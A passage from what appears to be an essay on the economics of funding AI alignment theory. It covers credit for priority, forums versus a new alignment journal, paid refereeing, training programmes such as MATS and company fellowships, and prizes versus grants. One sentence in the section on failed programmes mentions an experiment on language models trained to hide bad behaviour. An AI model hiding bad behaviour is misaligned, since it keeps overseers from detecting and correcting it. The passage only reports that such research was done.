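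A funder can still use the formula to see which guesses matter. In the example, paying for the programme up front is worthwhile if the theory has at least a 30 percent chance of being finished before the deadline, and a funder can ask whether that is plausible without claiming to know the exact chance. But the answer depends mainly on the deadline, and there is no past record from which to estimate it. A funder can start ten small projects and pay people to state problems clearly without settling when the deadline will fall, but deciding how much to spend on work that needs ten years means choosing, in effect, between the forecasters who expect the crucial events in 2027 and those who expect them around 2050.

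## Credit for being first, and alignment theory done outside universities

A funder who pays for early theory still has to make sure that researchers work hard and publish what they find. Effort is difficult to check because a funder can't easily tell whether a theorist is thinking about the work. Academic science deals with both problems by giving credit to whoever publishes a result first.

### How credit pays for research

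In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists who publish a result give up nearly all ownership of it and keep only their colleagues' recognition that they found it. According to *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), he thought this reward system drove scientific change.

Researchers can lose credit for a discovery if they don't publish it. Gottfried Leibniz proved Fermat's little theorem, a result about prime numbers, before 1683 but left his proof in a manuscript. Leonhard Euler published essentially the same proof in 1736 and got the credit.

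Economists took up the subject later. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, argued that scientists differ from people who develop technology mainly in how urgently they disclose what they learn. A university chemist and a company chemist might run the same experiment, but only the university chemist would hurry to make the results public. In the paper's 1987 version, they attributed much of economists' neglect of science to Arrow's essay, which had led the profession to study inventions instead.

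Suppose a university wants Sally to prove theorems. If it pays her by the hour, she may not try very hard. If it pays her by the theorem, someone has to decide what each one is worth. Under the priority rule, other theorists make that judgement, and the university only has to look at her reputation. She also has a reason to publish quickly, because if Bob publishes the same theorem first, she gets nothing. Stephan and Levin (1996) wrote that this interest in being first goes a long way towards solving the public good problem.

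Stephan (1996), in *The Economics of Science*, described scientists' pay as having two parts, a salary they receive whether or not they discover anything and further rewards for being first. Few people would take a job that paid only for being first. Universities can justify the salary because their researchers also teach. But credit doesn't replace public money, and Dasgupta and David thought science would always need subsidies.

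The system of giving credit for being first has four requirements. Someone must record the date of each result. Other researchers must be able to judge whether the result is correct, and they must agree that it answers a question worth asking. Employers must care about the credit.

### Races and unfashionable problems

The rule also has well-known faults. Merton traced fraud, plagiarism and bitter disputes in science partly to the importance of being first. Because only the first team gets credit, one that finishes a week late may have little to show for years of work.

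The rule can also send too many people to the same problem. Suppose seven teams can choose between two problems that matter equally to society. Solving the fashionable one first earns 100 units of credit, and solving the unfashionable one first earns 10, because fewer people would notice the answer. Any team can solve either problem, and teams working on the same one are equally likely to finish first. If all seven choose the fashionable problem, each expects about 14 units, more than the 10 it could get by switching, so the other problem goes unsolved.

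Merton saw some value in the duplication. He thought all scientific discoveries were in principle multiple, meaning that if one person had not made them, another would have. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he also thought repeated discovery made other scientists more likely to take up the result promptly. This matters for alignment theory, where a correct result can go unused because too few people have heard of it.

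### Recording dates and finding referees

Alignment theorists can easily put a public date on their ideas. According to *AI Alignment Forum*, the forum opened in October 2018, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. Every post carries a date, as do papers on preprint servers, which publish work before peer review. Some work still leaves no public record. For example, MIRI kept most of its later research secret, and the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* was off the record unless speakers chose otherwise.

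Forum dates can help establish who did what first, as with the method that separates overlapping features in neural networks. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early results on the forum in December 2022. In September 2023 a group that included Sharkey released a paper applying the method to language models, and Anthropic published a larger and better-known study the next month. Another group had applied the older idea behind the method to a language model in 2021.

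It is harder to find people to judge the work. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who are starting a journal for the field, argue in *An Alignment Journal* that peer review is itself an under-supplied public good. If a referee spends 20 hours on a paper and finds an error that would have wasted two hours of each of 50 readers' time, the referee saves other people 100 hours but usually receives neither money nor public credit. Riedel and MacKinlay add that some kinds of alignment work have no suitable pool of referees.

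Established conferences have plenty of referees, but the referees are short of time. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reports that it received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its 2026 conference and reviewed almost twice as many as the year before. At Algorithmic Learning Theory, a smaller conference on the mathematics of machine learning, reviewers need not read beyond the first 12 pages of a submission, according to the conference's *Submission instructions*. Submissions must include complete proofs, but a mistake after page 12 could easily get through.

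### Disagreement about what counts as progress

Even a careful referee cannot settle whether a result matters if the field disagrees about the question it addresses. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI proposed functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as though its choice also determined the expectations of anyone who can predict its reasoning.

Suppose Bob has a secret whose exposure would cost him $10,000, and Sally threatens to reveal it unless he pays her $1,000. Most people would advise Bob to pay. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because a blackmailer who could predict his refusal would have had no reason to threaten him.

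The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), partly to explain why so few philosophers had accepted the theory. He agreed that the paper made a significant point, but thought it engaged poorly with earlier work and did not support its main claims. People known to refuse may well receive fewer threats, but Schwarz argued that this doesn't make refusing the rational choice for someone who has already received one. In the example, refusing would cost Bob $9,000 more than paying.

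Yudkowsky and Soares asked which kind of agent does best over all the situations it meets, whereas Schwarz asked which choice is best in Bob's situation. Both questions make sense, and a referee could not determine which one the theory ought to answer by checking the mathematics.

Theorists are still trying to agree on how to test decision theories. In 2025 Abram Demski proposed a definition of a fair decision problem, roughly one that penalises an agent only for the pattern of its decisions. A problem that fined everyone who believed in functional decision theory, whatever they chose, would be unfair. Daniel Herrmann wrote in his review of the paper that an agreed definition might let the field evaluate decision theories, which is difficult now because "many evaluation methods presuppose the very issues at stake". A later post in the *An Alignment Journal* series reprints his assessment.

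Demski's paper also shows how slowly ideas from forums can enter the academic literature. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. The next year Yudkowsky suggested testing such theories by asking whether an agent that used the theory would choose to keep using it. The first published proofs that updateless decision theory passes this test, under strong assumptions, appeared in 2025. The proofs may have been hard to find, but academic decision theorists also had little reason to look for them, because few of their colleagues knew of the question.

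Some of the best results in alignment theory may be questions. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a "no-coincidence conjecture", which is roughly that if a network has a very unlikely property, a short explanation of that property exists. Suppose a network has ten outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative on any input. If the outputs behaved like independent coin flips, all ten would be negative about once in every 1,024 inputs, and there would be about a 1 in 17,500 chance of this never happening on 10,000 inputs. If it never happens, the conjecture implies that something in the network's structure explains why.

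A proof or a counterexample would help interpretability researchers understand what they can hope to explain. Even without either, the conjecture is valuable because it gives other people an exact problem to work on. Mathematicians reward good questions. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is named after the man who posed it. But this credit usually comes after a field agrees that the question is important, which may take decades.

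Experimental researchers often apply a different standard. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind spoke about how theory could be more useful to experimentalists and said that many theoretical proposals remained disconnected. A theorist studying agents that do not exist yet might reply that it is too early to ask for such a connection.

### Posts and academic jobs

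The last requirement is that employers value the credit. University committees hiring lecturers usually count conference and journal papers, and forum posts seldom help. Workshop papers do little better, according to the journal's founders, because workshops don't provide formal publications. Machine learning conferences do, but the founders think these conferences favour short-term performance gains over long-term understanding.

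People without a university affiliation face smaller obstacles too. The Algorithmic Learning Theory conference takes submissions through a website that can take up to two weeks to approve a new account without an institutional email address. An independent theorist who learns of this a few days before the deadline could miss the conference.

Independent theorists also often lack the salary Stephan describes. If a lecturer's theorem fails, the university still pays for teaching. An independent researcher who attempts a difficult proof on a one-year grant may have nothing to show when the grant runs out, and so has a reason to choose safe problems or write a persuasive research plan instead.

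Forum credit has value within the field. Non-profit institutes and donors read the forums, and the new journal links to its editors' forum profiles alongside their academic publications. But this credit loses much of its value when a researcher applies for an ordinary university job.

### How the three strands compare

Formal verification meets all four requirements. It has long-established conferences, including Computer Aided Verification, where Katz and his colleagues published their 2017 work on collision-avoidance networks. Because a computer checks each step of a proof, referees can concentrate on whether the specification is correct. Xavier Leroy, who led the work on CompCert, now holds a chair at the Collège de France.

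Interpretability researchers can publish theory at the large machine learning conferences, but the most influential work doesn't always appear there. Anthropic published its paper on superposition on its own website, and other researchers adopted the ideas. They could test the claims on small networks, so they didn't need to rely on a conference's peer review. Anthropic's reputation also helps its papers get attention that an unknown author's might not.

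Agent foundations has the weakest arrangements for giving researchers credit. They can publish in neighbouring fields, as the inventors of logical induction did in 2017 when they presented a short version of their work at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. But their papers must also interest researchers in those fields, and some important questions in agent foundations do not.

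| | Formal verification | Interpretability theory | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where dates are recorded | Conferences, preprints | Conferences, preprints, company websites | Forums, preprints |
| Who can judge the work | Many specialists, helped by proof checkers | Many machine learning researchers, fewer theorists | Very few people |
| Agreement on the question | Usually high for ordinary software | Partial | Low |
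| Who values the credit | Universities, industry | AI companies, universities | Mainly small non-profits and donors |

For verification the table describes work on ordinary software, not attempts to specify honesty in a language model.

### New conferences and a journal

Several groups have tried to give alignment research better places to publish. AAAI added a special track on alignment to its 2025 conference, with its own issue of the proceedings, and repeated the track in 2026. The first entries in dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* listing are a technique for making language models safer and a method for explaining image classifiers, but the list is alphabetical, so they are weak evidence of how much theory the track accepted. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI listed 58 items in its proceedings in July 2026, on a wide range of subjects, including which tasks people want robots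 to do.

The ILIAD conferences concentrate on theory. *Announcing ILIAD* invited more than 100 researchers to Berkeley in 2024 for sessions on subjects including agent foundations. *Announcing ILIAD2* promised peer-reviewed proceedings for the second conference, ODYSSEY, and these included Demski's paper. The third conference took place in August 2026 and was announced as an event for 150 to 200 people.

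ODYSSEY also tried paying referees. Its organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to the referee who wrote a public summary. Each paper received about two and a half reviews, at a total cost of roughly $850. The first reports arrived promptly, but referees were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers could not tell how much of the early speed came from the money and how much from the conference deadline.

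Riedel and MacKinlay built their plans for the *Alignment Journal* on this trial. They proposed to pay reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, to double that for an excellent review, and to add $100 for each week a review arrives before the four-week deadline. The writer of the public summary would get $300 more. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500.

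Referees can sign these summaries and earn credit as well as money. The credit may matter more to some of them, because employees of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and many foreign students, cannot accept the payments.

Some of the journal's rules address the faults of the priority system. According to *The Alignment Journal*, the journal's September 2026 announcement, editors will accept papers that explain or combine existing results, even if they contain nothing strictly new. The editors also want negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can state why they failed. That would give researchers credit for reporting dead ends of the kind MIRI kept secret.

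The rules make it harder to publish work that raises new questions. A conceptual argument must be "precise enough to be wrong", and editors will reject essays that set out a research agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Riedel worried in an online discussion that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal. A journal that wants to impress university committees has good reason to be strict, but a theorist whose best idea is still vague will probably have to keep using the forums.

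The senior editors come from universities, companies and non-profits. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Vanessa Kosoy, who co-invented infra-Bayesianism; and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who left a permanent post at the University of Melbourne for the non-profit Timaeus. Alignment theorists can therefore get academic posts, but they may prefer a good post elsewhere.

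In September the journal was inviting selected authors to submit papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is too early to judge the papers it publishes, let alone whether hiring committees will respect them. A pooled donor fund paid for its first year, so it also needs to find lasting support.

### The case for forums

Many alignment researchers doubt that the field needs journals. The founders of the Alignment Forum thought a website could review work faster and more thoroughly than a journal. They were right about speed. Researchers who submitted papers to AAAI's 2026 alignment track by the August 2025 deadline waited 14 weeks for a final decision, according to AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, while a forum post can attract detailed criticism within a day. If alignment results are needed within a few years, that delay is a serious drawback.

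Formal review can also be shallow. A commenter on the forum post *The case for a journal of AI alignment* said that the only useful feedback on their several refereed physics papers had been a typo correction. Forums are also open to people without credentials and to ideas that don't clearly belong to an academic field. Updateless decision theory began as a forum post, and it is hard to see which journal would have published it in 2009.

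The journal's founders accept that forums are fast and that a few papers receive deep scrutiny there, but they complain that experts seldom give a careful reading to work outside the most popular posts. Popularity can also depend on fashion, so forums may lead researchers to neglect unfashionable problems, as the priority rule does. Theorists with long, technical proofs have the most to lose, because few readers will work through them without pay.

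A funder doesn't have to choose between the two. The Unjournal, a non-profit, pays experts to write public evaluations of research that is already online, and its *Team Discussion* (2026) discusses whether to cover more technical AI safety work. Riedel and MacKinlay consider about $3,000 a paper a reasonable amount to pay referees, and estimate that the research behind a typical American paper costs $50,000 to $200,000. At $3,000 each, expert evaluations of 200 forum posts and preprints would cost $600,000, less than 2 percent of the Alignment Project's budget. Researchers would not have to wait for a journal, and people outside the field would have a more reliable guide than a post's popularity.

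## Trained researchers as a product of funded research

A grant for theory pays for both a result and a researcher's training. Some economists of science think the training is usually worth more than the result. If they are right, a funder can gain from a project whose theorems nobody ever uses.

### People or papers

Keith Pavitt, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, made this argument for years. In *What makes basic research economically useful?*, Pavitt (1991) complained that economists paid too much attention to the few fields whose findings lead directly to technology, and neglected the much larger number whose skills contribute to most technologies. He later wrote in Times Higher Education that businesses valued basic research less for its "discoveries" than for expertise in solving complex problems, especially in the form of trained researchers.

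Some of Pavitt's evidence came from patents. His *National policies for technical change* (1996) reports that journal articles made up only 7.2 percent of the sources that American patents cited in 1994. Universities wrote about 70 percent of such articles, so they supplied roughly 5 percent of the cited information, although they did about 17 percent of all research and development. Pavitt concluded that firms must be getting something else from universities.

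However, citations are a poor guide to how much a firm owes to a theory. Few patents cite Einstein's 1905 paper, but the physicist Gerald Holton, quoted by the National Research Council, remarked that if photoelectric devices had to carry a label describing their origins, the label would list that paper prominently.

Comparing countries gives a better argument. Pavitt (2002), in *Knowledge about knowledge since Nelson & Winter*, pointed out that many small countries in north-western Europe do relatively more basic research than the United States. If anyone could use published knowledge for free, these countries would be wasting their money. Their spending makes more sense if it trains people who can understand research published elsewhere.

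*The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Salter and Martin, 2001) reviewed the statistical studies, surveys and case studies. The University of Sussex credits the review with persuading policymakers to think of the benefit as "talent not technology". However, Salter and Martin found six kinds of benefit, whose importance varied between fields and industries, and said that no simple model could cover them all.

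Martin and Tang (2007) wrote in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, an update of an earlier review, that many studies rank hiring skilled graduates as the most important way firms benefit from basic research. One of these studies, by Christian Zellner, found that scientists who moved into industry mostly brought methods of solving complex problems and seldom applied the latest theories. But a survey of large European companies found that they relied heavily on publications to learn about public research. Such surveys also depend on the opinions of research managers at big firms, who may not know where an idea came from. The evidence supports treating trained people as a major product of basic research, but doesn't establish that they are always the main one.

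Arrow mentioned training only in passing, calling the way teaching and research support each other in universities "something of a lucky accident" for the economy. His theory gave governments a reason to pay for research, but it did not imply that researchers would also be good teachers. Because universities both teach and do research, a grant that lets a professor prove theorems also gives her students problems to learn on. A research institute without students misses most of this benefit. MIRI, for example, ran workshops and summer programmes, but otherwise taught mainly its own staff.

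### Who pays for general training

Pavitt thought training was the most important reason for public subsidy, because trained researchers can leave and take their skills to another employer. Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) gives the standard analysis of this problem. Becker distinguishes general training, such as learning linear algebra, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, such as learning a firm's internal software, which is useful only at the firm that gives it.

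Suppose Bob produces $100,000 of value a year at an AI company, and a $60,000 course would raise this to $130,000 at any AI company. If his employer pays for the course and keeps his salary at $100,000, a rival can offer him $125,000. To keep him, the employer has to match what he is worth elsewhere, so it never gets its $60,000 back. A firm in a competitive labour market will therefore pay for specific training, which makes a worker more productive only at that firm, but not for general training, which makes him equally more productive at other firms.

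Becker did not conclude that too few people would be trained. Bob keeps the extra $30,000 a year, so he can pay for the course himself and recover the cost in two years. He could pay by accepting a lower salary while he learns. *Beyond Becker* notes that apprentices in earlier centuries often worked for very low pay or paid their masters. This weakens Pavitt's argument, because researchers changing jobs doesn't by itself create a shortage. A shortage also requires that trainees can't afford the training or that their wages don't reflect its full value.

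Wages in alignment theory leave out much of the work's social value. No company will pay someone a higher salary for learning agent foundations, although their research might eventually protect millions of people, so neither the trainee nor an employer has a financial reason to pay for the training. AI companies do compete to hire interpretability researchers, so trainees in that field could more easily pay for their own training if they had savings or could borrow.

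Companies do sometimes pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke's *Beyond Becker* (1999) attributes this to imperfect labour markets. In their *Why Do Firms Train?*, the employer knows a worker's ability better than its rivals do. Suppose that rivals, unsure how good Bob is, offer him only $115,000 after the course. His employer can keep him for $116,000, gain $14,000 a year, and recover the $60,000 in a little over four years. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) adds that an employer who can also teach firm-specific skills has more reason to pay for general ones.

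### The main training routes

The longest training route is a doctorate. The National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, which is open to most sciences, pays a $37,000 stipend and $16,000 towards the university's costs each year for three years. Five years at that rate would cost $265,000. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, offers doctoral fellowships specifically for AI safety, with a $40,000 stipend in the United States, tuition and $10,000 for research expenses.

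Shorter programmes train many more people in alignment. The largest is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs participants with experienced researchers for about twelve weeks. It had trained roughly 450 people by the end of 2025 and planned for 120 more in the summer of 2026. Most of its projects are experimental, though Vanessa Kosoy and others have supervised work in agent foundations. ARENA, a course in London lasting about a month, teaches the programming skills behind interpretability research.

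Agent foundations has smaller programmes. MIRI began running summer fellowships in 2015. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings in researchers from fields such as physics, biology and philosophy. Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, has run fellowships on the mathematics of agents. These programmes have published much less than MATS about what their participants did next.

AI companies run fellowships too. In 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students $150,000 for a year's work on alignment, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month of computing for four months, a total of roughly $125,000 each. Anthropic has reported that over 40 percent of its first group of fellows later joined the company full-time.

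| Route | Length | Published support per person |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation fellowship | 3 years | $53,000 a year |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, plus housing and food |
| OpenAI's 2023 fellowship | 1 year | $150,000 |
| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | About $65,000 in pay and $60,000 of computing |

Anthropic's fellowship fits the economists' explanations of why firms train. The company learns far more about a researcher from four months of joint work than it could from an interview, and the fellow learns how its staff work. But most fellows also publish a paper, which lets rivals judge them. Pavitt credited Dasgupta and David with the point that open research helps employers choose whom to hire. A fellow with a good paper can bargain for a higher salary or leave. Concern about safety may also make the company willing to train people who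 will work elsewhere.

### What the alumni figures show

MATS has published the most detailed record of what its alumni do. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46 percent) replied. Of these, 49 percent worked in alignment jobs or internships, 29 percent did alignment research independently, and only one person worked on AI capabilities.

In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, looked up alumni online instead of surveying them. He found profiles for 242 of the 292 people who had finished before that year. About 80 percent worked on AI safety and 10 percent on capabilities, though only about six of those working on capabilities were at leading AI companies. This count is not exactly comparable with the earlier survey, because it covers more programmes and people had had more time to change jobs. Even so, the rise from 1 to 10 percent suggests that alumni who had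 left AI safety were less likely to answer the survey.

The online count also misses 50 people. If none of them worked on safety, the share would fall from 80 to 66 percent, which would still be high. But MATS staff decided which jobs counted as safety work, and the count doesn't separate theory from experiments.

Neither count shows how many alumni would have worked on safety anyway. The best outside estimate of that kind is for another programme, AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into small research teams. Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. The camp's organisers chose Arb and paid for the assessment, but it did address the right question.

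The cost of each additional safety researcher depends heavily on how many the programme adds. The stipend and computing for a MATS participant come to $27,000, before housing, food and staff. If the programme adds 30 safety researchers for every 100 participants, each costs at least $90,000. If it adds 5 to 10, each costs at least $270,000 to $540,000.

### When an AI company hires the graduate

Governments that fund ordinary science expect companies to hire the researchers it trains. The National Research Council described public funding of university research as a subsidy to private research and development, and considered this a benefit. A drug company that hires a publicly trained chemist makes better drugs, and patients benefit. Alignment differs because a trained researcher could either make AI safer or make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

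Suppose a donor spends $50,000 training Sally in interpretability theory, and an AI company then hires her. Whether the donor has succeeded depends on what she does there and what the company would have done without her.

| Without the programme, the company would have | Sally works on | Result for the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Left the safety job unfilled | Safety | Success, with one more safety researcher |
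| Hired someone slightly weaker | Safety | A small gain in quality |
| Trained Sally itself | Safety | A $50,000 subsidy to the company |
| Hired someone slightly weaker | Capabilities | A subsidy, with some added risk |

Many jobs don't fit neatly into the table. A researcher who finds out why a chatbot invents facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. The donor's money was still well spent if the company would not have done the work otherwise and people outside the company benefit. If customers would have demanded the same improvement, the company should have paid for it.

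Training would be harmful overall only if it moved many people into capabilities work. Suppose that, in line with MATS's figures, 80 of 100 graduates work on safety and 10 on capabilities, and that without the programme 50 would have worked on safety and 2 on capabilities. The programme then added 30 safety researchers and 8 capabilities researchers. It did net harm only if each added capabilities researcher does more than 3.75 times as much damage as each added safety researcher does good. That seems unlikely, because far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities.

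The programme could even reduce capability work, since many applicants are good programmers who are already interested in AI. If 15 of the 100 would otherwise have joined teams that build more powerful models, the programme moved 5 people away from that work. But a person hired for safety may later move to a capability team or share a finding that helps one, and job titles may not show this.

Companies that gain from outside training could contribute more to it. In football, a club that signs a young player as a professional generally owes money to the clubs that trained him. Similarly, an AI company could pay MATS $50,000 for each graduate it hired, enough to train another person. But MATS would then earn more by sending people to companies than to universities or government institutes. General donations from the companies would avoid this, though each company would prefer to let its competitors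 pay.

### When the teachers leave too

Most new AI PhDs in North America now take jobs in industry. According to Stanford's AI Index, which uses an annual survey of computing departments, about 41 percent took industry jobs in 2011 and a similar share stayed in academia. In 2022, 71 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia. These figures cover AI as a whole, so they may not describe the few students who write theses on alignment theory.

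Companies also hire the professors. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted more than 200 AI professors who left North American universities for industry, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raise less money. Gofman and Jin thought the most likely reason was that the students learned less about AI.

When a company hires a theorist away from the field, the field's loss can be much larger than her salary. If she had been supervising one new researcher a year and stays at the company for ten years, the company gains one theorist, but the field may lose ten new ones. The loss is smaller if other supervisors take her students, but agent foundations has few senior people who could.

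Some researchers continue to teach while working at companies. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability group, has supervised dozens of people through MATS. He can do this because interpretability researchers can work on open-weight models without seeing DeepMind's secrets. A company whose theorists work mainly on unpublished methods would find it harder to let them supervise outsiders. Supervisors' time appears to be scarcer than applicants, so a donor could do a lot of good by paying for it.

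### What a funder should do differently

If training is a large part of the return, a failed theory programme can still produce value. MIRI's secret research programme failed, but Evan Hubinger, who worked there, moved to Anthropic and led a well-known experiment on models trained to hide bad behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, another former MIRI researcher, went on to run Redwood Research. If a $5 million programme fails but trains eight people who each do an extra $400,000 worth of useful work, society recovers $3.2 million of the cost.

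It is hard to know how much credit MIRI deserves for this. Both men were able before they arrived, so MIRI may have attracted them to the field more than it trained them. A different project might have trained them equally well. The training argument is therefore a reason to fund difficult research in general, and it doesn't show that agent foundations is a better subject than interpretability theory. It supports a particular theory programme only if that programme teaches skills or attracts people that other programmes would not.

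Pavitt's emphasis on a broad range of fields also applies to alignment. Paul Christiano earned his doctorate in theoretical computer science, and Daniel Murfet came to alignment from pure mathematics. A large cut to the National Science Foundation's budget could therefore reduce the supply of alignment theorists several years later, even if every dedicated alignment fund kept growing.

Funders should track researchers' careers as well as their papers. The Alignment Project could record which students and assistants worked on its sixty projects and check where they work two and five years later. A programme could compare the lowest-ranked applicants it accepted with the highest-ranked ones it rejected, who were probably about equally good. If 70 percent of the accepted group and 60 percent of the rejected group later worked on safety, the programme's effect would be about 10 percentage points.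 MATS's 80 percent figure does not come from such a comparison.

Short deadlines reduce the value of long training. Suppose the median deadline is two years away. A student starting a five-year doctorate has an 18 percent chance of finishing before the deadline, compared with 92 percent for someone starting a twelve-week programme. Leaving aside research done during the training, the doctorate would have to make its graduate about five times as useful as the programme's graduate to be the better choice. If the median deadline is 24 years away, the chances are 87 percent for the doctorate and 99 percent for the programme, and the doctoral graduate would need to be only about 15 percent more useful.

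This comparison undervalues doctorates, because students produce research as they learn, sometimes the best of their careers. A funder could also pay third- or fourth-year students to move to alignment problems. Their earlier training has already been paid for, and they can start at once.

The deadline also affects what a short programme should teach. Martin and Tang warned that students who spend part of their degree on industrial projects should not lose the general skills that last longer. If the deadline is two years away, teaching people to use today's interpretability tools may be the best a programme can do. If it is twenty years away, those tools will be obsolete long before then, but the ability to turn a vague question into a precise one will probably still be useful.

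## Prizes and grants for theoretical results

A funder who wants a theorem can give researchers a grant, which pays for their work whether or not they succeed, or promise a prize to whoever proves the theorem.

### Who knows the cost and the value

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts, of which grants are a loose kind, and found that the best choice depends on what the government knows before the work begins. According to Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes*, Wright showed that prizes and contracts beat patents if the government knows each project's costs and benefits as well as the researchers do. When a patent holder charges for an invention, some people don't use it. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, compare this to a tax on a single product, which generally does more harm than raising the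 same money through broad taxes.

Patents can work better than prizes or grants when only the researchers know what a project would cost and what its result would be worth. A firm that pays for a bad idea loses its own money, so firms drop bad ideas without the government's help. Prizes use only part of this knowledge, because the sponsor has to know roughly what the result is worth but can let researchers judge whether they can produce it.

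Suppose a foundation values a proof at $1 million. Three teams could each spend $300,000 looking for it, and only the teams know that their chances of success are 80, 40 and 10 percent. If the foundation offers a $500,000 prize, the strongest team expects to win $400,000 and enters, while the others expect $200,000 or less and stay out. The foundation gains $400,000 on average. If it instead gives a $300,000 grant to a team picked at random, the average chance of success is 43 percent and the foundation gains about $133,000. The prize loses some of this advantage if weak teams overestimate their chances and enter anyway.

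| Who knows the value | Who knows the cost | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Funder and researchers | Funder and researchers | Prize or contract |
| Funder and researchers | Researchers only | Prize |
| Researchers only | Researchers only | Patent, if the law allows one |

Nobody can patent a theorem, so patents are no help to a funder of alignment theory. A funder who can't tell which theorems would be valuable has to choose capable people and let them decide what to work on, which is roughly what a grant does.

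Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed a way to combine patents with prizes. The government would ask firms to bid for a new patent to learn its value to a private owner. It would then offer the inventor that amount times a fixed markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners, and make the invention free for everyone. If the top bid were $50 million and the markup were two, the inventor would receive $100 million. To give firms a reason to bid what they thought a patent was worth, the government would sell a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder. Kremer thought the main weakness was probably collusion, because an inventor could bribe firms to bid high.

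Kremer's leading example was the French government's purchase of Louis Daguerre's photographic process in 1839. Daguerre and his partner received pensions totaling 10,000 francs a year, and within months Daguerre's manual had appeared in a dozen languages. French records contain no patent in Daguerre's name, so the government was paying him to reveal a secret. That makes the case a better precedent for alignment theory than the auction, because a government can pay a theorist to publish, but no firm would bid for a published theorem it could already use for free.

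### What makes a good target for a prize

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1908, the German industrialist Paul Wolfskehl's will offered 100,000 marks for a proof. The problem was clearly defined, and mathematicians could check a proof. Andrew Wiles collected the prize in 1997, when it was worth about $50,000.

The prize probably had little to do with Wiles's success. He had wanted to solve the problem since childhood, and he worked on it for seven years while Princeton paid his salary. He relied on a connection that researchers discovered in the 1980s between Fermat's equation and another branch of mathematics, and no sponsor in 1908 could have offered a prize for finding it. He also worked mostly in secret. Williams lists secrecy as a general drawback of prizes, since competitors may hold back early findings that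 would help one another.

Most basic research has no target as clear as Fermat's equation, and Williams found wide agreement that this is why prizes seldom suit it. Even a clear target can be too demanding. Nobody won the $1 million that the Rockefeller Foundation offered in 1994 for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost less than 25 cents, and be usable by health workers with a primary education and two hours of training.

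A sponsor can offer a prize without naming a target. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, call this a blue-sky prize, and the Nobel Prize is an example. Judges have to decide what the work is worth, and researchers have to trust them. Maurer and Scotchmer note that a sponsor can earn some of this trust by promising to award the prize to the best entry, whatever it turns out to be. The sponsor then saves no money by judging the entries harshly.

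Entrants for either kind of prize have to fund their own work. Suppose Sally needs $80,000 to support herself for a year and has a 20 percent chance of proving a theorem. A $400,000 prize would cover her costs on average, but four times out of five she would earn nothing. A foundation that funds many theorists can bear that risk much more easily than she can.

### Effort that the funder cannot see

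A grant protects Sally from this risk but gives her less reason to work hard. Kremer argued that researchers who receive money in advance may do little, or may choose subjects of purely scientific interest. The second concern matters less when the funder wants basic research.

Gallini and Scotchmer replied that researchers who "take the money and run" will struggle to get another grant. They said ordinary government grants work much like prizes, except that the researcher first has to convince the sponsor that the work might deserve one. A good reputation may be enough.

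The prospect of another grant is a weaker incentive when the deadline for alignment theory is near. If the median deadline is two years away and Bob has a three-year grant, there is only a 35 percent chance that there will be time for another useful grant when his ends. He may care about the result for its own sake, but the funder can't rely on the usual incentive.

### Evidence on prizes and long grants

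Good evidence on prizes is scarce because nobody can observe what inventors would have done without them. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) partly avoids this problem by studying the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions for farm machinery. Between 1839 and 1939 inventors entered 15,032 machines and the Society made 1,986 awards. Its engineers tested entries on working farms, and at the ploughing trials they measured the force needed to pull each plough.

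From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule, whichever machines were improving at the time. It therefore wasn't favoring machines that were already improving quickly, which would have made the prizes look effective even if they did nothing. Patents rose in the categories whose turn had come. Inventors who did not enter the competitions also patented more in those categories, and Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors had simply switched from other kinds of machinery.

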